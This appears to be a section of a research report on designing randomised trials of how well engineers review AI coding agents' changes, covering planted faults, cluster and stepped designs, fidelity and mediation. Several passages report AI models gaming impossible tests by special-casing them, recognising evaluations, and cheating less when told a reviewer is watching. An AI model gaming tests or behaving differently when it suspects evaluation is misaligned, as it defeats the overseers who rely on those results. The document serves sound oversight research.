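- *Exposure*: she follows the checker more often if it has advised her on more of her earlier changes, because people like to work in a consistent way.
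- *Capacity*: she follows it less often as warnings accumulate, because she has time to investigate only so many.
- *Trust*: she follows it less often as she sees it make more mistakes.

For the exposure model, let *e* be the share of earlier changes on which she received advice, *b* her starting probability of following it, and *a* the strength of the influence of earlier cases. She then follows the advice with probability *b* + *ae*. Let ρ be the share of planted faults that she would approve on her own but that the checker advises her to refuse. The checker therefore raises the share she refuses by:

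**effect = ρ × (b + ae)**

If the company randomises single changes, *e* is about one half. If it gives some engineers the checker for every change and gives other engineers no checker, *e* is 1 for the engineers who have it. The two trials therefore differ by *aρ*/2 on average. In the other two models, earlier cases lower the probability, and *e* is multiplied by the share of changes with a warning or by the checker's error rate. The table assumes that ρ is 0.4, that the checker warns about half of all changes, and that it is wrong about a fifth of them.

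| Model | Probability of following the advice | Effect if changes are randomised | Effect if engineers are randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.3 + 0.4*e* | 20 points | 28 points |
| Capacity | 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.5*e* | 21 points | 18 points |
| Trust | 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.2*e* | 22.8 points | 21.6 points |

Randomising single changes would understate the benefit of full adoption under the exposure model and overstate it under the other two. All three influences could operate at once, so the company could not simply correct the result afterwards.

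Imai and colleagues tested whether one case affected the next and found no evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected this kind of influence. It reordered the cases but kept the share in which the judge saw the score at about half, and in their model the influence depends on that share. They also found that the judge agreed with the score somewhat more often on days when the judge saw it in more cases, but the correlation was only about 0.26, and they call this far from conclusive.

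The model is mostly theoretical. Raji and Liu applied it to simulated judges using the Dane County data, and left it to others to test whether real people behave this way. It also assumes that people who receive no advice decide as they did before advice was introduced. This seems doubtful for review. An engineer who is used to warnings may take their absence as a sign that the code is safe, or she could learn from the warnings what to look for and get better at reviewing code without them. Either effect would affect how she reviews the changes that were meant to show what current review achieves.

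The company should assign each engineer to one kind of review for long enough that she gets used to it. Engineers on the same team talk and copy each other's habits, so the company should randomly assign whole teams, which is called cluster randomisation.

### The cost of randomising people

Cluster randomisation requires a larger trial, because an engineer's judgements resemble one another. A careful engineer tends to catch many of the planted faults and a hurried one to miss many, so the 25th judgement from the same person adds less information than the first judgement from somebody new. The *intraclass correlation* measures this resemblance, as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. The *design effect* is the factor by which it inflates the variance:

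**design effect = 1 + (judgements per person − 1) × intraclass correlation**

A trial that gives 40 engineers 25 planted faults each produces 1,000 judgements. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the trial is about as informative as one with 1,000 / 3.4 ≈ 294 independent judgements.

| Trial | Judgements | Design effect | Effective judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
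| 40 engineers, 25 faults each | 1,000 | 3.4 | 294 |
| 40 engineers, 50 faults each | 2,000 | 5.9 | 339 |
| 80 engineers, 25 faults each | 2,000 | 3.4 | 588 |
| 40 engineers in teams of five, 25 faults each | 1,000 | 5.4 | 185 |

Doubling the number of faults helps far less than doubling the number of engineers. With 40 engineers, the effective number cannot exceed 400, however many faults the company plants. The last row assumes that the company randomises teams and that judgements by two engineers on the same team have a correlation of 0.02. Even this small correlation removes more than a third of the remaining information.

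Suppose one kind of review stops 40% of misaligned behaviour and the other stops 60%, and half of the engineers use each. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about ±6 points with 1,000 independent judgements, ±11 points with 294 effective judgements and ±14 points with 185. The trial could probably detect a 20-point improvement but would often miss a 10-point one.

By contrast, randomising single changes would keep the margin at about 6 points, because each engineer would use both kinds of review and her general ability would cancel out. This simpler trial is more precise, but carry-over from earlier cases could bias its estimate of the effect the company wants to measure. In this example, randomising engineers gives a smaller typical error if that bias is more than about 5 points. For randomising teams, the threshold is between 6 and 7 points. The bias was 8 points in the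 exposure example but only 3 in the capacity example. A company with reason to expect little carry-over, perhaps because the redesign only rearranges the screen, could reasonably randomise single changes.

### Introducing the redesign team by team

In a stepped design, teams switch to the new arrangement at different times, in random order, so the company does not have to leave half of them on current review for the whole trial.

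| Teams | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Current | Redesigned | Redesigned | Redesigned | Redesigned |
| 3 and 4 | Current | Current | Redesigned | Redesigned | Redesigned |
| 5 and 6 | Current | Current | Current | Redesigned | Redesigned |
| 7 and 8 | Current | Current | Current | Current | Current |

Each engineer would receive about five planted faults in every four-week period. Six of the teams provide results under both kinds of review, so differences in ability between them partly cancel out. Trainers can also work with two teams at a time. Teams 7 and 8 switch only after the trial is over, so there are always teams on current review to compare with, whereas in a standard stepped design every team switches before the end.

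The company has to compare different teams in the same weeks. If it only compared each team before and after its switch, it could mistake any other change for an effect of the redesign. For example, a release deadline in week 13 might make everyone less careful, and the redesign would look worse than it is because most of its results come from later weeks. Adjusting for time makes the estimate less precise, so a statistician should simulate this schedule to find out how much precision would remain. The effective numbers above apply only to a trial in which each team stays in one condition.

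A staggered start also shows whether the effect changes as people get used to the redesign, which few trials examine. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changing behaviour. They separate the effect at a given time into parts. Suppose that in weeks 13 to 16:

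- engineers who have never used the redesign stop 40% of planted faults
- engineers who have just started using it stop 60%
- engineers who have used it throughout stop 50%
- engineers who used it until now and have just lost it stop 35%

The *immediate effect* is then +20 points, the *habituation effect* is −10 points, and the *global effect* of full adoption is their sum, +10 points. The *skilling effect* is −5 points, because engineers who lost the redesign do worse than those who never had it. A trial that reported only the global effect would miss both the initial gain and the later decline. The company might prevent that decline with refresher training. Measuring the skilling effect would also provide more direct evidence on whether assistance erodes reviewers' skills than the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite.

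To estimate all of these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "double wedge", in which some people start late, some stop early, some always have the assistance and some never do. With five periods this requires ten different schedules, too many for a company with eight teams. In simulations where people increasingly followed the algorithm, the design also needed at least about 175 decision-makers when carry-over was strong, and about 3,678 when it was weak, to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising single decisions did. The simpler schedule therefore suits this company better. It can still compare teams that have just switched with teams that switched eight weeks earlier, though only roughly.

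### Planting faults in live work

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing human overseers by inserting synthetic failures, known bad outputs or replays of near misses into the work they are asked to approve. It suggests that people with enough time and resources first examine past cases where nobody is sure of the right answer, and that the organisation then compare their findings with what overseers catch under a normal workload.

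Realistic faults are hard to write by hand because engineers may notice that the style differs from the agent's. One solution is to let the agent produce them. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave Anthropic's coding models tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks, always by adding a special case to fit the faulty test. A company could run its own agent on impossible tasks in an isolated environment and save the cheating changes along with the agent's explanations.

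This would give it real faults, but most would be of one kind and perhaps easy to catch. In Ghosh's experiment, an AI judge caught all 55 cheats by the three models tested, and the models disclosed every one when asked for a final report. The company should therefore add faults hidden by specialists, such as a small change that sends customer data to an outside address, and report the results for each kind separately.

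**Frequency.** With 25 faults among 1,000 reviews, 2.5% of an engineer's changes would contain a planted fault, which is 25 times the assumed rate of real misalignment. Like other tests with frequent faults, the trial will therefore probably overstate how many misaligned changes engineers normally stop. But to encounter 25 faults at the assumed rate of 0.1%, each engineer would have to review 25,000 changes, which would take about ten years. The estimated difference between current and redesigned review may be more reliable, if rarity affects both about equally. The company could check this by planting faults at 1% in some teams and 4% in others, although eight teams would give only a rough answer.

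Engineers should know that the trial includes planted faults but not which changes contain them. A few people outside the teams would keep the list where neither reviewers nor agents can read it. The announcement will probably make engineers more suspicious, so the company could wait several weeks before it starts counting the faults they catch. It should also decide in advance when to tell engineers what they missed. Immediate feedback might train them, as it seems to have trained airport screeners, and this would be a separate intervention. The company could withhold feedback from everyone until the end or give it equally to all teams.

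**Safe removal.** After an engineer approves a planted change, a control that the team cannot access should keep it out of the main code. The company would withdraw the sound versions in the same way, so that a withdrawal would not reveal a fault. Engineers may run the code during review, so it must be harmless when run. For example, a planted data leak could send made-up records to an address the company controls. Someone with access to the list of planted changes should be on call to check any alarm an engineer raises. Otherwise, a planted fault could set off a costly emergency response or, worse, staff could dismiss a real attack as part of the trial.

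**Consent.** The trial deceives people at work and records their mistakes, and an employee may find it hard to refuse an employer's request. The company should explain the trial beforehand, consult staff representatives, and let engineers decline without giving a reason. Managers should see only team results and never use them to decide pay or promotion. If mostly confident engineers agree to take part, though, the trial will overstate how well those who decline perform. Participants would also lose 500 hours of work in total if 40 engineers each reviewed 25 faulty and 25 sound planted changes, at 15 minutes per review.

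### What rare faults do to the results

A good detection rate can still leave engineers with an alarm they learn to ignore. Suppose that 0.1% of changes are misaligned and that reviewers detect 80% of them, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Out of 100,000 changes:

| | Misaligned | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 80 | 9,990 | 10,070 |

Only 80 of the 10,070 alarms, or 0.8%, are true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. A trial in which half of the planted changes were faulty would hide this problem, because about 89% of alarms on those changes would be true at the same detection and false alarm rates. The company should recalculate the share of true alarms using a realistic rate of misalignment. Many of the false alarms may still be useful, since an engineer who suspects sabotage may find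 an ordinary bug instead.

The trial also can't show that review almost never fails. Suppose engineers catch 60 out of 60 planted faults. If they miss each fault independently with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. A perfect score is therefore consistent with missing roughly one fault in twenty. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence, engineers would have to catch 299 faults in a row.

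Independence is also hard to achieve. If 12 engineers caught five faults each, the intraclass correlation of 0.1 would make the 60 judgements equivalent to about 43 independent ones and raise the upper limit to nearly 7%. If the 60 faults were variations on one trick, the result would apply only to that trick.

Unknown kinds of misbehaviour are harder to test, because nobody can list them and draw a random sample. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about studies of misuse, which have to concentrate on a few pathways and can't rule out the others. The company can at least measure how well engineers catch unfamiliar faults. It could describe some kinds of fault in the training, keep others secret, and ask specialists who have not seen the training to invent more halfway through the trial. If engineers stop 70% of the familiar kinds and 30% of the unfamiliar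 ones, the lower figure is the better guide to a new kind of misbehaviour. Even 30% may be too optimistic, because people invented those faults and an agent might think of something they would not.

### Agents that recognise the test

A major advantage of planted faults is that the agent doesn't have to misbehave during the trial, and the fault is the same whether or not the agent suspects a test. But an AI system that recognises a test can still distort any part of the trial that depends on its behaviour, including the isolated runs that produce faults.

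Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to read transcripts and decide whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. The study did not measure whether models think about this unprompted or act on it. The result matters for automated review because an automated reviewer also reads transcripts. If it can tell planted changes from ordinary ones, it may be more suspicious of the planted ones and score better in the trial than in normal use.

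Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models showed a similar difference. But suspicion may have been more common in scenarios that were obviously dangerous. One model also reasoned that it was probably in an evaluation and still performed the unsafe action. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, telling Mythos 5 that a target was real did not make it attack less often.

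The company can check how artificial its tasks look by comparing how often agents mention being tested in the trial and in ordinary work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison but warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. A large difference would be a reason to redesign the tasks, but a small one would not prove that the agents took them for ordinary work. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends that evaluators restrict their claims to account for test recognition. The company might therefore claim only that its agents rarely cheated on these tasks under these conditions.

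### Whether review deters misbehaviour

Agents might also misbehave less when they expect a reviewer. Planted faults can't measure this effect because the company decides how many there are. Ghosh tested for it by adding one sentence to Sonnet 5.5's instructions for the same 60 impossible tasks.

| Sentence added | Tasks on which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
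| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Each sentence reduced cheating substantially, and the model solved the ordinary versions of the tasks as often as before. The plain rule had the largest effect even though it mentions no reviewer, so the results don't establish that the model cheated less to avoid being caught. The notices may have worked partly because they made clear that special-casing was unwelcome, in which case the company could get the same benefit from clearer instructions without reviewing anything.

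To separate these explanations, the company could test agents in an isolated environment under four conditions: no added sentence, the rule alone, the review notice alone, and both. If agents cheat less with both than with the rule alone, the prospect of review probably reduces cheating beyond the rule's effect. Ghosh's tasks would be a poor choice because the model cheated only once with the rule in place, which left almost no cheating for the notice to reduce. The company would need tasks where cheating is more tempting, or a much larger number of tasks.

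A notice can also have unintended effects. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents shared a chat. Telling them that a human auditor reviewed the chat doubled the number of posts about their own tasks. Most of these posts reported a contradictory test, so the agents may have treated the auditor as someone to report problems to. They also cheated slightly less, but that comparison was exploratory.

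The company should report the number of harmful acts that get through in the isolated tests as well as the share of planted faults stopped, because the share does not measure deterrence. Suppose agents face 1,000 tempting tasks and cheat at the rates Ghosh found, about 367 times without a notice and 100 times when they expect a person to review the work. If engineers stop half of the cheats in either case, about 183 get through without the notice and 50 with it. The share stopped could even fall while safety improves, if the notice deters clumsy cheating and leaves only the subtle kind. During the main trial, agents on all teams should receive the same notice, so that the company does not mistake a difference in their behaviour for a difference between reviewers.

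### Models replaced during the trial

The trial would last 20 weeks, and the agent's developer may replace or alter the model in that time. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a model that began refusing far more requests after an update, although the researchers using it thought it was still the same model.

If only some teams receive a model update during the trial, the trial can no longer separate the effect of the redesign from that of the new model. If all teams receive it on the same day, the comparison between them remains fair, but the result describes review of a changing agent. Paskov and colleagues suggest asking developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. The company should ask for this guarantee and, if it can't get one, move every team to the new version at the start of a four-week period and record which version produced each change.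 It should not delay a security fix for the sake of the trial.

Planted faults from the old model may also become unrealistic. When a new version arrives, the company could run it on the same impossible tasks, add the resulting faults to the collection, and keep some of the old ones. If engineers stop a smaller share of the new faults than of the old ones in the same weeks, the new model's faults are probably harder to catch. If they stop a smaller share of both than before, the engineers may have become less careful.

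If the company can't run a randomised trial, it may still be able to learn from introducing an update or a new review tool. Companies often introduce new tools to a few teams at a time, and one of the experts suggested using this as a natural experiment. This works best if the order depends on something unrelated to how well people review, such as office location. If the most enthusiastic teams go first, the company will probably overestimate the benefit.

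## Measuring delivery, mechanism and setting alongside a trial

A process evaluation of the redesigned review would have to run during the 20 weeks of the trial, because engineers will soon forget why they approved a change. *Examining fidelity in the INFORM trial*, about a team-based health care programme, recommends measuring fidelity while a trial is under way. It warns that researchers who ignore fidelity may keep an ineffective intervention or discard a sound one that staff delivered badly.

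Evaluators should collect the same information from teams on current review and teams on the redesign. *Intervention description is not enough*, a case study of seven trials, found that staff often delivered something different from the plan. Partway through one trial, a lead researcher reported that the two interventions being compared might be less distinct than intended. In the coding company, teams on current review could pick up parts of the redesign from colleagues, which would make the redesign look less useful than it is.

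### What engineers deliver

Moore and colleagues suggest collecting basic measures from everyone and studying a small, deliberately chosen sample more closely. The company could log the reviews of all 40 engineers and interview or observe a few, such as those with the longest and shortest queues.

| Measure | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: share of harmful acts that came before an engineer | List of planted changes, system logs | Logs miss anything an agent does outside the recorded channels |
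| Time spent on each change | Timestamps in the review tool | The window may be open while the engineer is elsewhere |
| Evidence opened, such as requirements and test results | Record of files and pages opened | Opening a file does not mean reading it |
| Tests run | Saved commands and results | Engineers may only rerun the agent's tests, or may test outside the recorded tool |
| Authority used | Refusals, escalations and the final fate of each change | Few refusals may reflect sound code, timidity or pressure |

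The log should also record what the engineer saw. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. If the company counted that command as reviewed, it would overstate reach.

Authority is hard to measure from refusals alone, but planting faults in some of the changes helps. Suppose an engineer's notes show that she recognised the faults planted in eight changes, but she refused only three of those changes. She had reason to refuse all eight, so something held her back, and an interview might reveal whether it was her manager, her queue or her own doubts.

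### Fidelity to form and fidelity to function

The redesign asks engineers to follow certain steps, but teams may have good reasons to carry them out differently. Health researchers faced the same difficulty in the early 2000s, and some had given up on randomised trials of community programmes because they thought a trial required every site to do the same thing. Hawe, Shiell and Riley (2004) proposed in *Complex interventions* that researchers standardise the function of each component and let its form vary. For example, a trial might require that family doctors learn a certain skill, but let each site choose how to teach it. Fidelity would then mean acting in line with the theory of how the intervention works.

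In the coding trial, a central function is to produce evidence that the agent neither created nor selected. Imagine three teams:

- Team A writes new tests for the requirements that no existing test covers.
- Team B looks after a payment system that is hard to run in isolation, so its engineers work out by hand what the code should return and compare that with what it would return.
- Team C ticks every box on the review checklist, including "tests run", but runs only the agent's tests.

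Judged by function, Teams A and B are delivering the redesign and Team C is not, though an evaluator who counted completed checklists would rank Team C highest. Team C resembles the nurses Westbrook and colleagues observed, who completed most double-checks but did hardly any independently.

Judging by function is risky because an evaluator can describe almost anything as serving that function. Hawe and colleagues warn against using complexity as an excuse for "anything goes". The company should therefore write down before the trial what counts as independent evidence, and have two assessors classify a sample of reviews without knowing which team or condition each came from.

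Evaluators can also easily slip back into measuring form. The Norwegian home-care trial described by Dalbak and colleagues requires at least one case conference per patient but lets municipalities decide when and where to hold it. This flexibility is sensible, but a count of conferences would not show whether anyone at them worked out what was wrong with the patient.

### Understanding, diagnostic evidence and doubt

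The programme theory predicts that engineers will understand a change, look for evidence that could expose a fault, and act on any they find. Evaluators can measure each step.

**Understanding.** Shortly after an engineer decides on a change, an evaluator could ask her to predict what the code will do with two or three unusual inputs. Each prediction is right or wrong, so her score does not depend on how fluently she talks. If each engineer had four ten-minute interviews every four weeks, the company would get 800 interviews, which would take about 133 hours of engineers' time. The interviews should cover ordinary changes as well as planted ones, so that engineers cannot infer from an interview that a change contains a planted fault. The main weakness of these interviews is that an engineer may work out the answer during the interview.

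**Diagnostic evidence.** A test is diagnostic if its result depends on whether the fault is present. Every faulty change in the trial has a matching sound version, so evaluators can measure this directly by running an engineer's tests on both. A test could have exposed the fault if it passes on the sound version and fails on the faulty one, but not if it passes on both, however much work went into it. This measure misses faults that engineers find by reading, so evaluators would also need to look at the engineers' notes.

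**Acting on doubt.** The review tool could let engineers mark a concern, and evaluators could then track whether it led to a refusal, an escalation, a test that resolved it, or only reassurance from the agent. A high share ending in reassurance alone would suggest that engineers notice problems and then let the agent talk them out of their concerns. But many doubts go unrecorded, and providing a button for concerns may prompt engineers to have more of them.

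### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes a more demanding test of understanding. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. The auditors would choose the work and study it in advance, but give its contributors too little notice to fill gaps in their knowledge. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, contributors could use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers.

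Contributors must thoroughly understand the design, the software's behaviour and the process they followed, and they must know the findings and analysis well. They do not have to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. At least one person must be able to answer questions on each important aspect. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the developer must pause any release that depends on the work until the contributors fix the gap.

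Part of the motivation is a study of code review in open-source AI projects. Among changes with no detected AI use, about 80% received a human review in both early 2024 and mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their earlier rate, and to 36% for changes with detected AI use. The practice of review seems to have held up better than its effectiveness as a check. This evidence is only suggestive, because contributors were also submitting far more code, and cleaner or more repetitive code needs fewer comments per line.

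Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits it takes to find at least one failure. If a share *f* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* independent audits find a failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one requires 17 audits if *f* is 25% and 90 if *f* is 5%.

But finding one failure is much easier than comparing two kinds of review. If 25% of audits fail under current review and 10% under the redesign, 40 audits of each would give a 95% margin of error of about ±16 points on that 15-point difference, so the company could easily miss it. The proposed pilot would use roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time for 22 audits, or about 45 hours each, so 80 audits would take about 3,600 hours. Short interviews therefore suit the trial better, perhaps with a few full audits to check whether the interviews miss serious gaps.

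The method is also untested. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot that found no gaps could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audits didn't work. The company could partly resolve this by asking engineers about changes they had never reviewed as well. If they scored as well on those, the questions would be measuring general knowledge.

Even a valid audit would measure how well engineers understand a change, not whether they detect problems in it. An engineer might explain a change well and still miss one line that leaks data, or she might refuse a change because of an oddity she cannot explain. The audit design also lets a team pool its knowledge, which is reasonable for a large research project but less so when an engineer approves a change alone.

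### Why a measured step does not prove the mechanism

Suppose the redesign works, and engineers who use it also run more tests of their own. The extra tests may *mediate* the effect, meaning that the redesign leads engineers to test more often, and this produces part of the benefit.

Analysts often look for mediation by adjusting for the measured step and seeing how much of the effect remains. This can be badly misleading. Suppose that tests contribute nothing, and that careful reviews stop 80% of planted faults while careless ones stop 30%. Engineers run their own tests in 90% of careful reviews and 10% of careless ones. The redesign raises the share of careful reviews from 20% to 60%.

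| Reviews compared | Stopped under current review | Stopped under the redesign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Engineer ran her own test | 65% | 77% | 12 points |
| Engineer ran no test of her own | 31% | 37% | 6 points |

When the analyst compares reviews with the same testing status, the effect shrinks from 20 points to between 6 and 12. She might then attribute about half of the benefit to the tests, although they produced none of it.

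*Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) sets out an assumption, sequential ignorability, that would justify such an analysis. First, the treatment must be as good as random, given what researchers measured beforehand. Second, among people with the same treatment and the same earlier characteristics, the intermediate step must also be as good as random. Randomising teams ensures the first condition but not the second, because engineers choose whether to test. Researchers cannot confirm from the data that the assumption holds. Measuring carefulness during the trial would not solve the problem, because the redesign itself changed carefulness.

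A company might instead run two experiments, one to show that the redesign increases testing and another to show that testing increases detection. Imai and colleagues give a numerical example in which even this fails. Here it is in terms of code review:

| Share of reviews | Tests under redesign / current review | Fault stopped with a test / without one | Change in faults stopped through testing |
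|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes / no | No / yes | One fewer |
| 30% | No / no | Yes / no | None |
| 10% | No / yes | No / yes | One more |
| 30% | Yes / yes | Yes / no | None |

The redesign raises the share of reviews that include a test from 40% to 60%. Engineers would stop 60% of faults if every review required a test, compared with 40% if tests were forbidden. Yet the extra testing prompted by the redesign lowers the share of faults stopped by 20 points. Most of these tests come from engineers who would otherwise have spotted the fault by reading, but who are falsely reassured when the test passes.

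The example is contrived, but simpler problems are common. According to the research blog Data Colada, an analysis can credit a measured step with the effects of unmeasured ones, and measurement error can produce false signs of mediation. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) concludes that even experiments face special threats when researchers use them to study intermediate steps.

The company can still learn something from its measurements. If the redesign did not increase independent testing, more testing cannot explain the improvement. If testing did increase, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn the conclusion that testing explains the improvement. The company may not need to answer this question to decide whether to keep the list of untested requirements. It can remove the list for some randomly chosen engineers in a later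 trial, which would show what the list achieves but not exactly how it works.

### Recording the setting

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees what. Its *task layer* covers the work, the AI system, the people using it and their organisation. Its *oversight layer* covers the goals, tools, staff and organisation of oversight. Users of the template then describe how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene. They can do this separately for real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of trends, and compliance oversight.

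At the coding company, the reviewing engineer would provide real-time oversight, and the staff who track the agents' recurring errors would provide systemic oversight. Filling in the template might reveal that engineers expect the security team to check where data goes, while the security team expects the engineers to do it. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk in their hiring example, where two designated overseers could each leave the job to the other. Members of their own group completed the four example templates. The examples therefore show that experts can use the template to find gaps, but not that using it makes oversight more effective.

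The template describes an arrangement at one moment. To see how conditions differ and change, the evaluators also need repeated measures:

| Feature | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Changes waiting and approval requests per hour | Ten hard changes can take longer than fifty easy ones |
| Skill | Score on a fixed set of faults before the trial, time spent on that code | The faults may not represent the ones engineers meet later |
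| Incentives | Written targets, anonymous interviews about what managers reward | People may not admit that speed counts for more than care |
| Escalation | Time until a second engineer responds, share of objections upheld | Engineers who expect no support may stop escalating |
| Drift | The measures above in every four-week period, plus changes of model, staff and rules | Twenty weeks may be too short to see skills decline |

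Workload is especially important to measure because, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes, review can get worse when approval requests are too frequent or rushed. The redesign could itself lengthen queues, in which case it might work well in the first month and then become less effective as the queues grow.

Logs and targets still leave out much of what people do with a system day to day. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a proposal called FRAME to study this on a large scale. Panels of participants would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems in a test environment. Software would log whether they used or ignored the AI, how many steps they took, whether they overrode its recommendations and whether they went back to their old way of working. Participants would also describe in their own words what happened, including workarounds and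 when they gave up. FRAME would turn the results into six families of indicators, ranging from use and reach to organisational value and effects on society.

The company could borrow FRAME's idea of treating participants as reporters. If an engineer stopped writing down her expectations in week 9, the log would show it, and she could explain in a short report that the form took too long on small changes. But FRAME would be a poor substitute for a process evaluation of this trial. Its panels work on stand-in tasks outside the company, and it evaluates AI systems rather than the people who review them. Its infrastructure is still in development.

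### Stating the hypotheses in advance

To avoid explanations chosen afterwards, the company should commit to a few combinations of context, mechanism and outcome before the trial. For example:

| Context | Expected mechanism | Predicted outcome of the redesign | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the code and have short queues | They run diagnostic tests of their own | At least 25 more of every 100 planted faults stopped | Little gain, or a gain without more diagnostic tests |
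| Engineers have long queues | They copy the task description instead of writing their own expectations | At most 5 more stopped | A large gain |
| Managers reward the number of changes approved | Engineers recognise faults but withdraw objections | More faults recognised, few more stopped | Recognition and refusals rise together |

Evaluators should classify teams by their queues and incentives before the teams switch, because the redesign may alter both. Comparisons between these groups are still weak evidence, because the company did not randomly assign long queues and, with eight teams, one unusual team could produce the whole pattern. Bonell et al. nevertheless argue in *Realist randomised controlled trials* that trials can address this kind of question. The random comparison at least shows whether the redesign had an effect.

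Moore and colleagues recommend analysing process data before anyone knows the outcomes, where possible, and reporting which explanations came afterwards. *A multidimensional approach to assessing intervention fidelity in a process evaluation*, a protocol for two trials on unnecessary blood transfusions, states that nobody had cleaned or analysed the outcome or fidelity data when the protocol was submitted. In the coding trial, the process evaluators could write down a prediction for each team before they see how many planted faults it stopped. If they predict no gain for Team 5 because its engineers only reran the agent's tests, and Team 5 then improves as much as the others, something is wrong with the theory or the measurements.

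### Four patterns of results

Suppose the company counts delivery as good if engineers produce independent evidence in at least 70% of sampled reviews. It counts the redesign as having an effect if the redesigned review stops at least 10 more of every 100 planted faults than current review does.

| Delivery | Effect | Likely meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | The results fit the theory | Keep the redesign and look for cheaper versions |
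| Good | No | The theory is wrong, or a later step failed | Repair that step or drop the redesign |
| Poor | No | The trial did not really test the theory | Repair delivery and try again, within limits |
| Poor | Yes | Something else may be producing the benefit | Keep it for now and find out what works |

**Good delivery with an effect** is the most welcome result, but it doesn't show that every component helped. If writing down expectations takes most of the extra time, the company could test a version without it. The company should also keep planting occasional faults, since the benefit may fade.

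**If oversight was delivered well but had no effect**, the company should examine where reviews failed. If engineers' tests were independent but rarely diagnostic, the engineers may need help choosing what to test. If they recognised faults but approved the changes anyway, the company should examine incentives and escalation. If knowledgeable engineers with enough time ran sensible tests and still found nothing, improving review may not help, and the company should restrict what its agents can do.

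If the company drops the redesign, whether it should still keep review depends on how both kinds of review compare with the automated tests alone. If both stop many more faults than the tests do, the company should go back to the cheaper kind. If neither does, review adds little against these faults, but it may still catch ordinary bugs or discourage misbehaviour.

**Poor delivery without an effect** leaves the theory untested. If engineers skipped steps because of long queues, the company could shorten the queues and repeat the trial. But there should be a limit to these repeats. If engineers still don't follow the redesign after the company has given them time and training, the redesign doesn't work in that company, though it might work elsewhere.

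**An intervention can have an effect despite poor delivery.** Moore and colleagues give the example of a Welsh scheme that referred patients to exercise professionals. Staff delivered motivational interviewing and goal setting poorly, yet patients became more active. Before the researchers knew this result, they had analysed interviews which suggested that patients motivated one another. In the coding company, engineers might ignore the written steps but start discussing odd changes over lunch. If the company then required other teams to follow the written steps, it might spread the paperwork but not the discussions that helped. The evaluators should also consider that their measure of delivery may have missed what engineers were doing.

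The company can use these patterns only if it can tell an effect from no effect. If the estimated gain is 2 points with a margin of error of 14, the true effect could be between a loss of 12 points and a gain of 16. The company should call that result inconclusive, even if delivery was excellent.

If an analysis tried to avoid such difficulties by comparing only the engineers who followed the redesign closely with everyone on current review, selection could explain much of the difference, as with the surgical checklists. *Qualitative research to inform hypothesis testing for fidelity-based sub-group analysis*, from a trial of foot care to prevent falls, treats fidelity as something that may alter the size of an effect, and that possibility is still worth exploring.

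### How measurement changes the review

Engineers who expect an interview about a change will probably read it more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues count this as a benefit of comprehension audits, citing a 1996 experiment in which people checked automated advice more when they felt accountable for their decisions. In a trial, this effect complicates the comparison between redesigned and current review. Giving every team the same interviews makes the comparison fairer, but both kinds of review may look better than they would in ordinary work.

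The company could hold interviews only in randomly chosen weeks and compare the share of planted faults engineers stop in weeks with and without them. If engineers stop 55% of the faults in interview weeks and 45% in other weeks, the interviews may be useful in their own right, and the company could consider making them a permanent part of review. Engineers must not know in advance which weeks have interviews. Some of the benefit may also carry over into weeks without them.

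Evaluators also have to decide whether to correct delivery problems they find during the trial. Moore and colleagues advise against doing so continually in an effectiveness trial, because the results would then reflect a level of support that other workplaces won't have. The company should make an exception for real danger, such as a team whose agents can bypass review altogether.

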